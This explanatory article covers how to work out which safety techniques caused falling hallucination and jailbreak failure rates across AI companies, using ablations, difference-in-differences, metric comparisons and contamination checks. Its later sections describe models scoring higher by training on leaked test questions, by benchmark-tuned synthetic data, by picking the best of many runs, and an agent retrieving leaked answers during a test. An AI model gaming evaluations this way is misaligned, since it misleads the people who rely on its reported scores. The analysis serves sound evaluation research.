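# How to tell which techniques caused an industry-wide improvement in AI model safety

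## What it means for a technique to cause an industry-wide improvement

Companies that build large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, test each model for safety and publish the results in a document called a system card. The tests measure failures such as hallucination, in which a model presents a false statement as fact, and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's training to refuse harmful requests. When hallucination rates, for example, improve at many companies over the same period, each company tends to credit its own techniques, meaning the deliberate changes it made to the training data, training method or deployed system to make the model safer or more truthful. But the models may also have become larger, gained web access and been given different tests over that period, and any of these changes could lower a failure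 rate even if no safety technique had an effect.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains a typical claim. Astra refused a high share of a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, and OpenAI wrote that it believes this "reflects the effectiveness of our robustness training", which is meant to help the model withstand such prompts. The claim is true only if Astra would have refused fewer of them had OpenAI built it the same way but without the robustness training. The published results instead compare Astra with its predecessors, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and much else changed between those models. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) credits new training techniques for better refusal of cyberattack requests, but also describes alignment work that ran from pre-training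 to the grading of the model's outputs. The claim is plausible, since robustness training aims directly at the behaviour that improved, but testing it requires some knowledge of how developers build a model.

### How a model is built, and where a cause can act

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides AI development into six stages. In the first, before any training, developers collect data from across the internet and clean it by removing duplicates, filtering out harmful content and balancing topics and sources. Cleaner data is the earliest candidate cause of a lower hallucination rate, because a model trained on fewer falsehoods has fewer to repeat.

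The next stage is pre-training, in which the model learns from billions or trillions of examples. The run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips and produces a base model. Scale, meaning the size of the model and the amount of data and computation used to train it, has its effect at this stage. A larger model can store more facts, so it has to guess less often. Developers enlarge models mainly to make them more capable, so scale does not count as a safety technique, but it can improve a safety score.

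Post-training then shapes how the base model behaves. Developers train it further on chosen examples, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. They can reward factual accuracy, and they can also reward abstention (declining to answer or saying "I don't know"). OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes something close to rewarding abstention. The company gave the model tasks it could not complete, such as research questions with the browsing tool disabled, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. In post-training the model also learns to reason through intermediate steps before answering, but the gain from this also depends on how much computation the company allows for each answer.

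The public uses a system built around the model. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that adds a chat interface, content processing and web access to models such as GPT-5. This stage includes browsing, in which the model searches and reads web pages while it answers, and filters that block a bad output before the user sees it. It also includes the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the company supplies with every conversation. Companies sometimes address one fault at two stages. When a version of GPT-4o became sycophantic in 2025, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily, OpenAI withdrew it and adjusted the system prompt of the version that stayed in service. For GPT-5, OpenAI included a sycophancy score in the rewards used in post-training, which it considers more effective than changing the system prompt.

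A single release can change several of these at once. OpenAI trained GPT-5 both to browse more effectively and to hallucinate less when it had no web access. The causes are also becoming harder to separate. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used, rather than from model size alone. Many safety techniques are also applied during post-training, so holding model size constant no longer isolates their effects.

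### Cause as a difference between two outcomes

Statisticians define the effect of an action as the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it, all else being the same. The outcome that did not happen is called the counterfactual. In the notation of *Causal Inference* (2025), the effect on one unit is Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is the outcome with the treatment and Y(0) is the outcome without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same unit, because a patient, for example, either takes the drug or doesn't.

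*A Primer on Causal Analysis* (2018) explains that this difficulty disappears if the units being compared are identical. Medical researchers can't copy a patient, but a developer can copy a base model exactly and put one copy through post-training with the technique and another without it. The difference in their hallucination rates is the technique's effect, apart from chance variation between training runs. Only someone who has the base model and can pay for the second run can make this comparison, and for the leading commercial models that is usually the company that made the claim.

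The measured effect of a technique could also vary greatly with the counterfactual chosen. OpenAI refers to "improvements in robustness training", so Astra's predecessors evidently had some already. Comparing Astra with a version that had no robustness training would show whether such training works, but measuring how much the new training contributed to the gain over GPT-5.6 Sol would require a version of Astra that had the older training.

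A plain comparison of Astra with Sol supplies neither, because other things that changed along with the technique may also have affected the outcome. Such confounders can badly distort estimates of progress in AI. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute over one such estimate. Ho and colleagues had estimated that better algorithms made language model training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Whitfill replied that computing budgets and measured efficiency had risen together, and that correcting for this might cut the figure roughly tenfold.

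An ablation controls for confounders by training or running the model with and without one component while keeping everything else fixed. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) describes the leave-one-out form, in which researchers remove a single component from the full system, rerun the test and treat the difference in results as that component's contribution. The result holds for that benchmark and configuration, and may not carry over to others. Researchers have often skipped this step. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) criticised papers that proposed many tweaks at once without proper ablations, when sometimes a single change was responsible for the whole gain. Safe-completions, a technique used in GPT-5, trains the model to keep its answer safe instead of sorting requests into those to answer and those to refuse. OpenAI reported "internally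 controlled experiments" on this technique as well as a comparison with an older model, which is stronger evidence than a comparison of releases alone.

Where nobody has published an ablation, outsiders can sometimes compare groups of companies by difference-in-differences:

effect = (treated after − treated before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

Suppose that the hallucination rate per question falls from 20% to 12% at companies that adopted a technique and from 22% to 17% at companies that did not. The estimated effect is (12 − 20) − (17 − 22) = −3 percentage points, much smaller than the 8-point fall that the adopters could claim. This method is called difference-in-differences. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2025), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, call it arguably the most popular research design of its kind and regard the version with two groups and two periods as well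 understood. It assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the technique, both groups would on average have followed similar paths. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), which applies the method to software projects that adopted an AI coding tool, matches projects on their characteristics before adoption to make this assumption more believable. Close matches are scarce among the handful of leading AI companies. A company that is quick to adopt a new safety technique may also be the one spending most on larger models, in which case the trends would not have been parallel.

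### One model, one company, one industry

"This technique reduces hallucinations" can be a claim about a single model, and a good ablation is enough to support it. A claim about a company's progress also requires comparing the technique's effect with the total improvement. If the company's hallucination rate per question fell by 8 percentage points, and removing the technique from the new model raises it by 2 points, the technique works and accounts for a quarter of the improvement. For a claim about the industry, we also need to know how many models came to use the technique and when.

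Epidemiologists have divided credit for an improvement among several causes. Death rates from coronary heart disease in England and Wales fell by 55% between 1981 and 2000, while treatments improved and smoking declined. *Impact of Smoking Reduction on Coronary Heart Disease Mortality Trends* (Unal, Critchley and Capewell, 2003) estimates their contributions using a model called IMPACT. For each treatment, the model multiplies the number of patients by the share who received it, the relative reduction in deaths found in trials, and the share of such patients who die within a year. For aspirin given to men aged 55 to 64 after a heart attack, the calculation was 10,699 × 95% × 15% × 17%, or 259 deaths prevented or postponed.

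How widely a technique is used can matter more to its total contribution than how well it works. Emergency angioplasty, a procedure that reopens a blocked artery, cut the risk of death after a heart attack by 30%, twice as much as aspirin. But 4% of patients received angioplasty, compared with 79% for aspirin across all ages. Multiplying each treatment's effect by the share of patients who received it shows that aspirin contributed about ten times as much.

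The same reasoning gives a rough formula for AI models:

contribution to the industry's fall ≈ effect where adopted × change in the share of models that use the technique

In a hypothetical industry of ten companies with one model each, the average hallucination rate per question falls from 20% to 14%. One company adopts technique A, which halves its rate. Eight others adopt the weaker technique B.

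| Invented technique | Effect where adopted | Adopters | Contribution to the average | Share of the 6-point fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 points | 1 of 10 | 1.0 point | 17% |
| B | 4 points | 8 of 10 | 3.2 points | 53% |

Technique A is the better technique, but it accounts for little of the industry-wide improvement. The remaining 1.8 points, or 30%, came from something else, such as larger models. If the analyst weighted companies by number of users, and the company with technique A had half of all users, technique A would account for far more of the improvement.

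The formula uses the change in adoption because a technique that every company already used at the start explains none of the fall, however well it works. Unal and colleagues likewise calculated the benefit of treatments in both 1981 and 2000. Dates alone can rule out a candidate. For example, if most of the fall had happened by June and technique B reached most companies in September, B did not cause most of the fall.

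A technique's effect in a small model may not hold in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, needed 7.9 times less computation than an older design, the LSTM, to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a more demanding one. The study measured training efficiency and doesn't show whether the effects of safety techniques also change with scale, but an analyst who applies one effect size across an industry is assuming that they don't.

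How much credit a technique gets also depends on how improvement is measured. *Why choice of metric matters in public health analyses* (Gouda, Critchley and colleagues, 2012) examines the fall in heart deaths in the United States between 1980 and 2000. It reports that better treatment accounted for 52% of the deaths prevented but 35% of the years of life gained, because the people saved by lower risk factors tended to have longer left to live. Similarly, how credit for reducing hallucinations is split between two techniques could depend on whether the rate is measured per claim or per response.

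### Why shares of credit need not add to 100%

For simplicity, no company in the table has both techniques. Suppose instead that one model has both browsing and a reward for abstention, and that either alone would prevent a certain false answer. Browsing lets the model find the right answer, and the reward leads it to decline to give one. If either safeguard is removed, the other still prevents the false answer, so leave-one-out ablation gives each 0% of the credit. Adding each alone to a model that has neither would give each 100%.

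Leave-one-out shares can also add up to more than the whole gain. A model might abstain correctly only if it reasons long enough to expose a gap in its knowledge and has also been rewarded for admitting such gaps. Removing either one loses the whole gain, so each gets 100% of the credit. Epidemiologists see the same pattern in diseases with several causes. *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost* gives the example of heart disease that arises from smoking, inactivity and poor diet together. The same case counts under all three causes, so the shares can add up to more than 100%. Analysts have rules for dividing joint credit, but each rule involves a choice that the data do not determine.

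The closest thing in AI to a field-wide attribution is a study by Gundlach and colleagues, who tested improvements to language-model training one by one. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a combined gain of 21.7 times, but the measured gain was 7.9 times. They also estimated that two changes, the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and data, made up 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct (on a logarithmic scale) at 2023 levels of computation. That estimate is extrapolated from very small models, but it is a reason not to credit an industry's progress to a long list of techniques merely because each one worked when tested alone.

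### The order of work

Some of these steps depend on others, so their order matters. The first is to check what each company counted, and on which questions, at both dates, because if a change of test caused the fall, there is no improvement for a technique to explain. The second is to check for contamination, which is the presence of test questions and their answers, or close copies, in the training data. The next steps are to account for the two largest alternative explanations, first web search, then scale together with general capability (the common factor behind a model's scores on many unrelated tests). Safety techniques could have produced whatever part of the fall remains. Effect sizes for that part come from controlled experiments where they exist, and otherwise have to come from comparisons between companies and releases. The last step is to ask companies which techniques they used,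 in which models and from what date, because outsiders can rarely observe this.

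## Checking what fell, and by how much

To show that hallucination rates fell, someone must have measured the same thing in the same way at the start and end of the period. Many published trends don't meet this condition. One widely repeated claim is that the average hallucination rate of the major models fell from almost 38% in 2021 to around 8.2% five years later. *LLM Hallucinations*, an article by Tsymbal and Sergiienko for the software company Master of Code Global, gives both averages without naming the test, the models or the unit behind either. It is unclear where the claim originated.

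The reported drop isn't known to come from a single test used throughout, and most of the well-known hallucination tests are too recent to provide a 2021 baseline. Vectara, a company that builds AI tools for businesses, began tracking hallucinations in late 2023. OpenAI published its SimpleQA test in 2024, and the AA-Omniscience test came out in November 2025. TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, does date from 2021. Tsymbal and Sergiienko list it among tools for detecting hallucinations but don't connect the 38% figure to it.

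Their other numbers also conflict with the 8.2%. They put leading models at 1.3% to 1.9% on Vectara's leaderboard and write that even weaker systems there rarely exceed 3%. An average of 8.2% can't come from a test on which hardly any model exceeds 3%. The leading models they name include GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, which came out in 2024 and early 2025, so those results are weak evidence about 2026.

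Rates from different tests vary so much that mixing them can produce almost any trend. EliteContentMarketer's *AI Hallucination Rate 2026* lists a hallucination rate of 9.6% of claims for one OpenAI model and a 35% rate of false claims for chatbots answering questions about the news. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Sources* (2025) reports rates of up to 79% for newer systems on one test. The fall from 38% to 8.2% therefore needs no explanation until someone produces the measurements behind it.

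### Series with a known method

Vectara's leaderboard measures how often models' summaries of documents contain claims the documents don't support. Because the models are given the facts, the test measures faithfulness to a text and hardly depends on what the models know. According to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, companies cut this rate to 1% or 2%, but it rose again with reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. A technique that companies adopted steadily throughout this period would not explain that reversal.

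In late 2025 Vectara also moved the leaderboard to a larger set of longer documents, on which models hallucinate more often. An analyst can compare models within the old set or within the new one, but comparing a 2024 rate from the old set with a 2026 rate from the new one would show a rise that the longer documents may have caused.

HalluHard, a benchmark from 2026, is harder still. In conversations of several turns on legal cases, research questions, medical guidelines and coding, the model must cite sources for its factual claims, and graders check whether those sources support them. Because the benchmark is new, it can be used to compare current models and as a baseline for later ones, but it doesn't show a trend since 2021.

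*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest recent series. It tests models on 6,000 short factual questions covering 42 topics, in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. The model has no web access or other tools, and it is instructed to answer only if it is confident, because a wrong answer is worse than none. A second model grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

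If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, and *N* is their total, the three main measures are:

accuracy = *c* / *N*

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

index = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / *N*

The hallucination rate here is the share of questions the model answers wrongly, out of all those it does not answer correctly. The index runs from −100 to 100, and a model scores zero if it gives as many wrong answers as right ones.

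| Date | Version of the test | Model | Index | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | v1 | Claude 4.1 Opus | 4.8 | 1st |
| April 2026 | v1 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26.2 | 2nd |
| September 2026 | v1 | GPT-6 Astra (high effort) | 44 | 1st |
| Late 2026 | v1.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum effort) | 67 | 1st |

The first score comes from Jackson and colleagues, and the April score comes from a newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko. The last two come from *AA-Omniscience* and *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, leaderboards maintained by Artificial Analysis, the benchmarking company behind the test.

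The best score rose by 39 points between November and September, which is too much to be due to chance. Each question adds 1, 0 or −1 to the total, so with 6,000 questions the standard error of the index is at most about 1.3 points. The one-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 in September, however, could easily be due to chance.

The step from 44 to 67 is harder to interpret because the questions changed in October 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had made public, corrected faulty ones and added new ones, reducing the set to 3,000. It warns against directly comparing scores from the two versions. But most models scored lower on the new version, v1.1, than on v1, so the change probably hides some of the improvement. The company also publishes scores for the same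 models on both versions, which is the right way to join the two series.

The best score is also a poor summary of an industry. Jackson and colleagues tested 36 models at launch, and by April 2026 Doroshenko's ranking had 367 entries. The highest of 367 scores will tend to exceed the highest of 36 even if the typical model has not improved. In September the two leading models came from different companies and scored a point apart, so the gain was not limited to one company. Showing that the whole industry improved would still require scores from the same companies at each date.

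### Separating knowledge from willingness to guess

A model can make fewer errors because it knows more answers or because it guesses less when it doesn't know. The AA-Omniscience measures separate the two:

errors per question = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

The first factor is the share of questions that the model doesn't answer correctly, and the second is the share of those questions that it answers wrongly rather than abstaining. The formula follows from the definitions, so it works for any test that counts right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

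OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives such counts for two small models on SimpleQA, a set of short questions that each have one right answer. The last two rows below can be calculated from the first three.

| SimpleQA result | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
| Wrong, per question not answered correctly | 99% | 33% |
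| Wrong, per question attempted | 76% | 54% |

Errors per question fell by 49 percentage points, entirely because the newer model abstained more often than o4-mini. It answered slightly fewer questions correctly. If it had abstained as rarely as o4-mini, it would have been wrong on about 77% of questions (0.78 × 0.99), slightly more than the older model.

The newer model was also better at withholding answers that were likely to be wrong. It abstained on 51 percentage points more of the questions than o4-mini did, but its share of right answers was only 2 points lower. If a filter had blocked o4-mini's answers at random until 48% remained, it would have answered only about 12% of the questions correctly. An increase in stored facts can't have produced the fall in wrong answers, so an explanation has to start with how OpenAI trained the model to handle uncertainty.

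On AA-Omniscience, models with similar knowledge can also differ widely in their errors. At launch, GPT-5 and Grok 4 both answered 39% of questions correctly. GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81% and Grok 4's was 64%, which works out to wrong answers on 49% and 39% of all questions. Claude 4.1 Opus ranked first because, although it answered slightly fewer questions correctly (36%), it answered only about 31% wrongly.

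Later Claude models show the opposite pattern from the one on SimpleQA. The index is 100 times the difference between accuracy and errors per question, so readers can calculate the other two quantities from the published accuracy and index scores.

| Model | Test version | Accuracy | Errors per question | Hallucination rate, per question not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | v1 | 36% | about 31% | about 49% |
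| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1 | 67% | about 24% | about 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | v1.1 | 79% | about 12% | about 57% |

Fable 5.1 made fewer errors than Claude 4.1 Opus because it answered far more questions correctly. On the questions it didn't answer correctly, it was more likely than the older model to give a wrong answer instead of abstaining, so training in abstention doesn't explain the fall in errors. If it had kept the older model's hallucination rate, errors would have fallen to about 16% of questions instead of 24%.

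The size of each contribution depends on the order of the calculation, as with the shared credit described earlier. Changing accuracy first credits knowledge with a 15-point reduction in errors, and the extra guessing adds 8 points back. Changing the hallucination rate first makes those figures 23 and 15. In either order, knowledge lowered errors and guessing raised them.

The rise in the hallucination rate needs some care to interpret, because the two models failed on different questions. Claude 4.1 Opus failed on 64% of the test, including many questions on which it may have had no idea of the answer. Fable 5.1 failed on 33%, and on many of those it may have known enough to form a plausible guess. OpenAI similarly notes that a small model that knows no Māori can simply say it doesn't know, while a model that knows some has to judge how confident it is. Artificial Analysis could test whether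 Fable 5.1 really was more willing to guess by comparing both models on the questions that neither answered correctly.

GPT-6 Astra reached its slightly higher index with a different combination of knowledge and caution. Claude models held the top three places for accuracy in September, and the third scored 65%, so Astra's accuracy was at most 65%. With an index of 44, it was wrong on at most about 21% of questions, and its hallucination rate was at most about 60%. Since the two companies reached nearly the same score in different ways, a single technique is unlikely to explain both results.

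A low hallucination rate means little without the model's accuracy, because a model can achieve one by declining to answer. The lowest rate on the September leaderboard was 1%, achieved by MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training). A model of that size can store few of the facts in a test for experts. It almost never gave a wrong answer to a question it couldn't answer, which it could do by declining nearly every question. Jackson and colleagues foresaw the same problem with their index, where a model that declined every question would score zero and would have ranked fourth of the 36 at launch. They considered this rare because no model they tested attempted fewer than 42% of the questions.

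### The unit behind the rate

The size of the improvement in the SimpleQA results above also depends on the denominator. As a share of all questions, the hallucination rate fell from 75% for the older model to 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. As a share of attempted questions, it fell only from 76% to 54%. The second measure matters more to a user who has just received an answer, because it gives the share of the model's answers that were wrong.

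A long response may contain many claims, so errors can be counted per claim or per response. In its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI reported both measures for prompts typical of what the public asks ChatGPT, with browsing enabled. It found errors in 12.9% of the claims made by GPT-4o and 9.6% of those made by gpt-5-main, the faster of the main GPT-5 models, a fall of 26%. The share of responses with at least one major error fell by 44%.

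The second result differs from the first in counting only major errors, and gpt-5-main also made fewer claims per answer. At GPT-4o's rate of 12.9%, an answer with ten claims would contain 1.29 wrong claims on average. At gpt-5-main's rate, an answer with eight claims would contain 0.77, which is 40% fewer. Even if the rate per claim had not changed, going from ten claims to eight would have cut wrong claims per answer by a fifth.

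A company can lower its model's error rate per response by training the model to write less. That may be an improvement, but the user also gets fewer true claims. Longer answers can lower the error rate per claim. If two of the ten claims in an answer are wrong, the rate is 20%, and adding ten obvious truths halves it. When two models' answers differ in length, we need the number of correct and incorrect claims per answer as well as the rate.

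### Changes in which models people use

Rates taken from production traffic also depend on which models people use. A company might have a fast model that hallucinates in 12% of responses and a slower one that does so in 4%. If 80% of the traffic goes to the fast model, the average is 10.4%. If the company later sends 80% to the slower one, the average falls to 5.6%, although neither model has improved.

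The change in an average splits into two parts:

change in average = sum of (change in share × old rate) + sum of (new share × change in rate)

In the example, the first part is −4.8 percentage points and the second is zero. The average can fall even when every model gets worse. If the two rates had risen to 13% and 5% over the same period, the average would still have dropped, from 10.4% to 6.6%.

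Users in this example receive fewer false answers because the company changed its deployment and sent them to the better model. The company deserves credit for that, but the improvement isn't evidence that a new training technique worked. Epidemiologists face the same difficulty when they compare death rates in a young population and an old one, so they recalculate both rates for a single mix of ages. A company could likewise report its hallucination rate at both dates for a fixed mix of models. It should also fix the mix of prompts, since a chatbot will look better if its users start asking fewer questions about medicine and more about recipes.

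Averages over a leaderboard have the same weakness. When the organisers add fifty new models and retire twenty old ones, the average changes even if they don't retest any models. This is another reason to distrust an average for "major models" in 2021 and 2026, since hardly any model would have been on both lists.

### Tests built from earlier failures

Some companies build a test from prompts on which their existing models did badly. OpenAI has said it built its Production Benchmarks this way, to measure how models respond to requests for disallowed content. Such a test helps developers focus on known weaknesses. But the next model tends to score better on it even if it is no safer, because of regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

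Models vary from one attempt to the next, so some failures are due to chance. Suppose a model fails on 50 prompts every time and on another 500 prompts one time in ten. A single run produces about 100 failures, and its developer turns these into a test. When the same model takes that test, it fails on the 50 hard prompts again but on only about 5 of the other 50. The failure rate has gone from 100% to about 55% with no change to the model.

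Rerunning the old model on the finished test removes this effect. A second bias remains because the test includes prompts that only the old model fails but none that only the new model fails. Suppose each model consistently fails on 10% of all prompts, and the two sets of failures are unrelated. On a test made of the old model's failures, the old model will fail every time and the new one 10% of the time. A test made of the new model's failures would give the reverse result. The two models will look equally good only on prompts that were sampled at random or chosen without looking at either model's results.

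AA-Omniscience has a mild form of this bias. Jackson and colleagues tried candidate questions on models from many laboratories and used the results to keep the test difficult. The 2025 models therefore started at some disadvantage compared with models that played no part in the selection. Using many laboratories limits the bias, since no single model's weaknesses determine the questions. The bias seems unlikely to explain most of a 39-point rise, but nobody has measured how much it does explain. A few hundred questions written without using any model would be enough for a rough estimate.

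### Changes in the grader and in the model behind a name

Most of these tests use one language model to grade another, and the organisers replace the grader from time to time. Suppose a model gets 10% of its claims wrong, and the grader detects 90% of the false claims but also marks 5% of the true ones as false. The measured error rate is 13.5% (9% from real errors and 4.5% from true claims marked as false). With a better grader that detects the same share of false claims but wrongly marks only 2% of true ones, the measured rate would be 10.8%. The published rate would fall by a fifth even though the model had not changed.

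Graders make mistakes. OpenAI had people check the grader it used for GPT-5's production traffic, and they agreed with it on 75% of claims. OpenAI thought the grader was often right when they disagreed, because it caught errors that people had missed. Still, a quarter of its judgements were disputed, while the difference between gpt-5-main and GPT-4o was 3.3 percentage points. The comparison can still be sound if the grader makes the same mistakes on both models, but it would not be if OpenAI had used a different grader for each.

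AA-Omniscience has had three graders in a year: Gemini 2.5 Flash, then Gemini 3 Flash when Google retired the first, and then GPT-5.6 Luna in August 2026. The August update also changed the graders of two other tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that the update moved most models by less than a point on its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, and that the largest change was 2.7 points.

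That is reassuring about the overall score but less so about hallucination. AA-Omniscience made up 12% of the index at the time, so an 8-point shift in both of its components would have moved the overall score by only about one point. The company updated all its published results to the new method, so two models on the same day's leaderboard are comparable. Comparing a score printed in November 2025 with one printed in September 2026 is less reliable, so anyone measuring the trend should look up the older model's score on the current leaderboard instead of using the figure from its launch.

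A model can change while its name stays the same. During the sycophancy episode of 2025, OpenAI changed both the version of GPT-4o in service and its system prompt, but users saw the same name throughout. Settings can also affect scores. On the current AA-Omniscience leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 64, 65 or 67 depending on its level of reasoning effort. Results for the same model can also differ for reasons that nobody has published. OpenAI reported an error rate of 79% for o4-mini on SimpleQA in the model's April 2025 system card, and 75% in a September table. To measure a trend, a tester should record the exact version, settings and date, and keep the answers so that someone can regrade them later.

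The most direct check is to retest old findings on current models. Owen Queen and a colleague at Stanford tested 20 models for 50 behaviours that researchers had reported in earlier models. Nearly half of the behaviours had vanished, while three, including sycophancy, had grown stronger.

Some of the vanished behaviours may have been weaker than they first appeared. Researchers are more likely to publish striking results, so regression to the mean applies here too, and a few behaviours might have faded in a second test of the original models. We also can't determine from the retest which technique removed a behaviour, since the models differ in much more than their safety training. But the retest does make a single explanation for all the changes less plausible, because a cause that improved every kind of behaviour would not have left models more sycophantic.

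## Testing whether models have already seen the test

If a new model's training data contained a test's questions, comparing it with an older model on that test is unfair, even if both get the same questions and are graded the same way. This contamination lowers the hallucination rate just as real progress would. Suppose a model answers 30% of a test's questions wrongly. Its successor is no better, but its training data included 40% of the questions along with their answers. If the successor gets all of those right, its error rate will be 18% (0.6 × 30%). *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) calls this "an illusion of reduced hallucination". Old public tests are the most likely to be contaminated. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) reports evidence that TruthfulQA, which dates from 2021, is contaminated, so a fall in errors on it since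 then is weak evidence of progress.

Contamination is harder to define for factual tests than for reasoning tests, because a factual test asks about things the model should have read, whereas a maths test should contain problems that are new to it. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) counts earlier access to the material as contamination only if it lets the model reach its score without using the ability being tested. AA-Omniscience measures recall of published facts, so it is not contamination if a model learned a drug's approval date from a regulator's website. It is contamination if the model learned the date from a copy of the question and answer key, because its answer is then no evidence that it knows the many similar facts the test leaves out.

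Leaked answers lower errors by raising the number of right answers, so they can't explain the SimpleQA result described earlier, where the newer model gave slightly fewer right answers. They could produce a gain like the rise in Claude models' accuracy on AA-Omniscience from 36% to 67%.

### How a test reaches a model

The simplest way for a model to see a test in advance is to train on a verbatim copy. Public tests are posted on code-sharing sites and forums, where developers can pick them up when collecting training data. The effect on scores varies widely. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports training a small model on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six maths and science tests. It averaged 53.3% on those tests, compared with 42.5% for the same model trained on 15,000 clean examples. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*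 (2025), which also describes deliberately contaminating models, reports a gain of about 2 percentage points in one case and 79 in another.

Reworded or translated copies do similar damage and are harder to filter out. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a 13-billion-parameter model trained on rephrased test questions scored at the level of GPT-4, a much stronger model.

A company can also generate synthetic training data that matches a test's format, topics and difficulty but contains none of its questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes signs of such tuning in coding agents. When testers slightly changed the requirements or starting code of 89 familiar tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's success rate fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. On a hallucination test, this kind of training could increase abstention as well as right answers.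 A model that has practised saying "I don't know" to thousands of short trivia questions may have become more cautious in general, or only on questions like those. Testing it on long answers would help to show which.

Contamination can happen without training on the test, if the company uses test scores to choose between training runs. Suppose it makes 20 equally good versions of a model, whose measured error rates vary by chance around 20% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The lowest of these rates will typically be about 17%, and the company can truthfully report that figure for the version it releases. *NitiBench+* (2026) cites an audit that found a similar practice on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, where companies tested dozens of private variants and published the best.

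A model with web access can find the answers while it takes the test. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an agent called Tongyi Deep Research on six sets of medical questions. For nearly a quarter of the questions in one set, MedMCQA, it retrieved a page that gave away the answer. When it found a leaked answer, it was right more than 95% of the time on most of the sets.

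The estimate that this inflates scores by up to 4% is less certain. It appears to come from 149 questions in a harder set, where the agent scored 24.8% overall and 20.8% on the 77 questions where its searches found no trace of the test. The comparison assumes that those 77 questions were as hard as the rest, and a gap of that size could easily be due to chance with so few questions. The agent found an explicit answer to only three of the 149. Tests run without web access, such as AA-Omniscience, avoid the problem.

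### What each check can miss

The most direct check is to search the training data for the wording of the test. *Estimating Contamination via Perplexity* (2023) describes how developers did this for two early models. For GPT-3, they flagged any question that shared a 13-word sequence with the training data. For PaLM, they flagged any question if 70% of its eight-word sequences appeared in the training data. Such filters miss paraphrases and similar questions. *HARC* (2026), which proposes a way to make models refuse harmful requests more reliably, reports that the training data for one of the methods it compares shares topics with its jailbreak tests but no exact prompts. An exact-match search would not flag this overlap, but training on the same topics may still improve test results.

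Only the developer can search a model's training data. Outsiders can search public archives of the web instead, as *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) did for six multiple-choice tests. Between 1% and 47% of the questions had leaked, depending on the test. Models did significantly better on leaked questions in two tests, but in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the leak made little difference. *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation* (2025) found that models sometimes get leaked questions wrong. Finding a leak therefore doesn't establish that it raised the score.

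Another sign is memorised wording. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives the example of a maths question containing the phrase "Jerica is twice Louis' age". If a model is given only "Jerica is" and supplies the rest, it has very likely trained on the question.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* applies a stricter version of this check to four openly available base models and 20 tests. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted another test question as leaked only if the model wrote out the whole question, any options and the answer, all of which the researchers had not shown it. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and 7% of MMLU. The other three models reproduced none of OpenBookQA. No model reproduced more than 0.3% of TriviaQA,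 whose short factual questions most resemble a hallucination test.

When the researchers marked every leaked question wrong, ERNIE's average over the 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first place to last. This penalty is too harsh if ERNIE could have answered many of those questions without having seen them. Its OpenBookQA score, for example, fell from 98.6% to 14.2%. It had not recited the other 14.6% of the questions, so it must have answered about 97% of those correctly. Either the test is easy for ERNIE, or those questions had also leaked and the check missed them. The check is hard to apply to the leading commercial models, because their developers don't release the base models.

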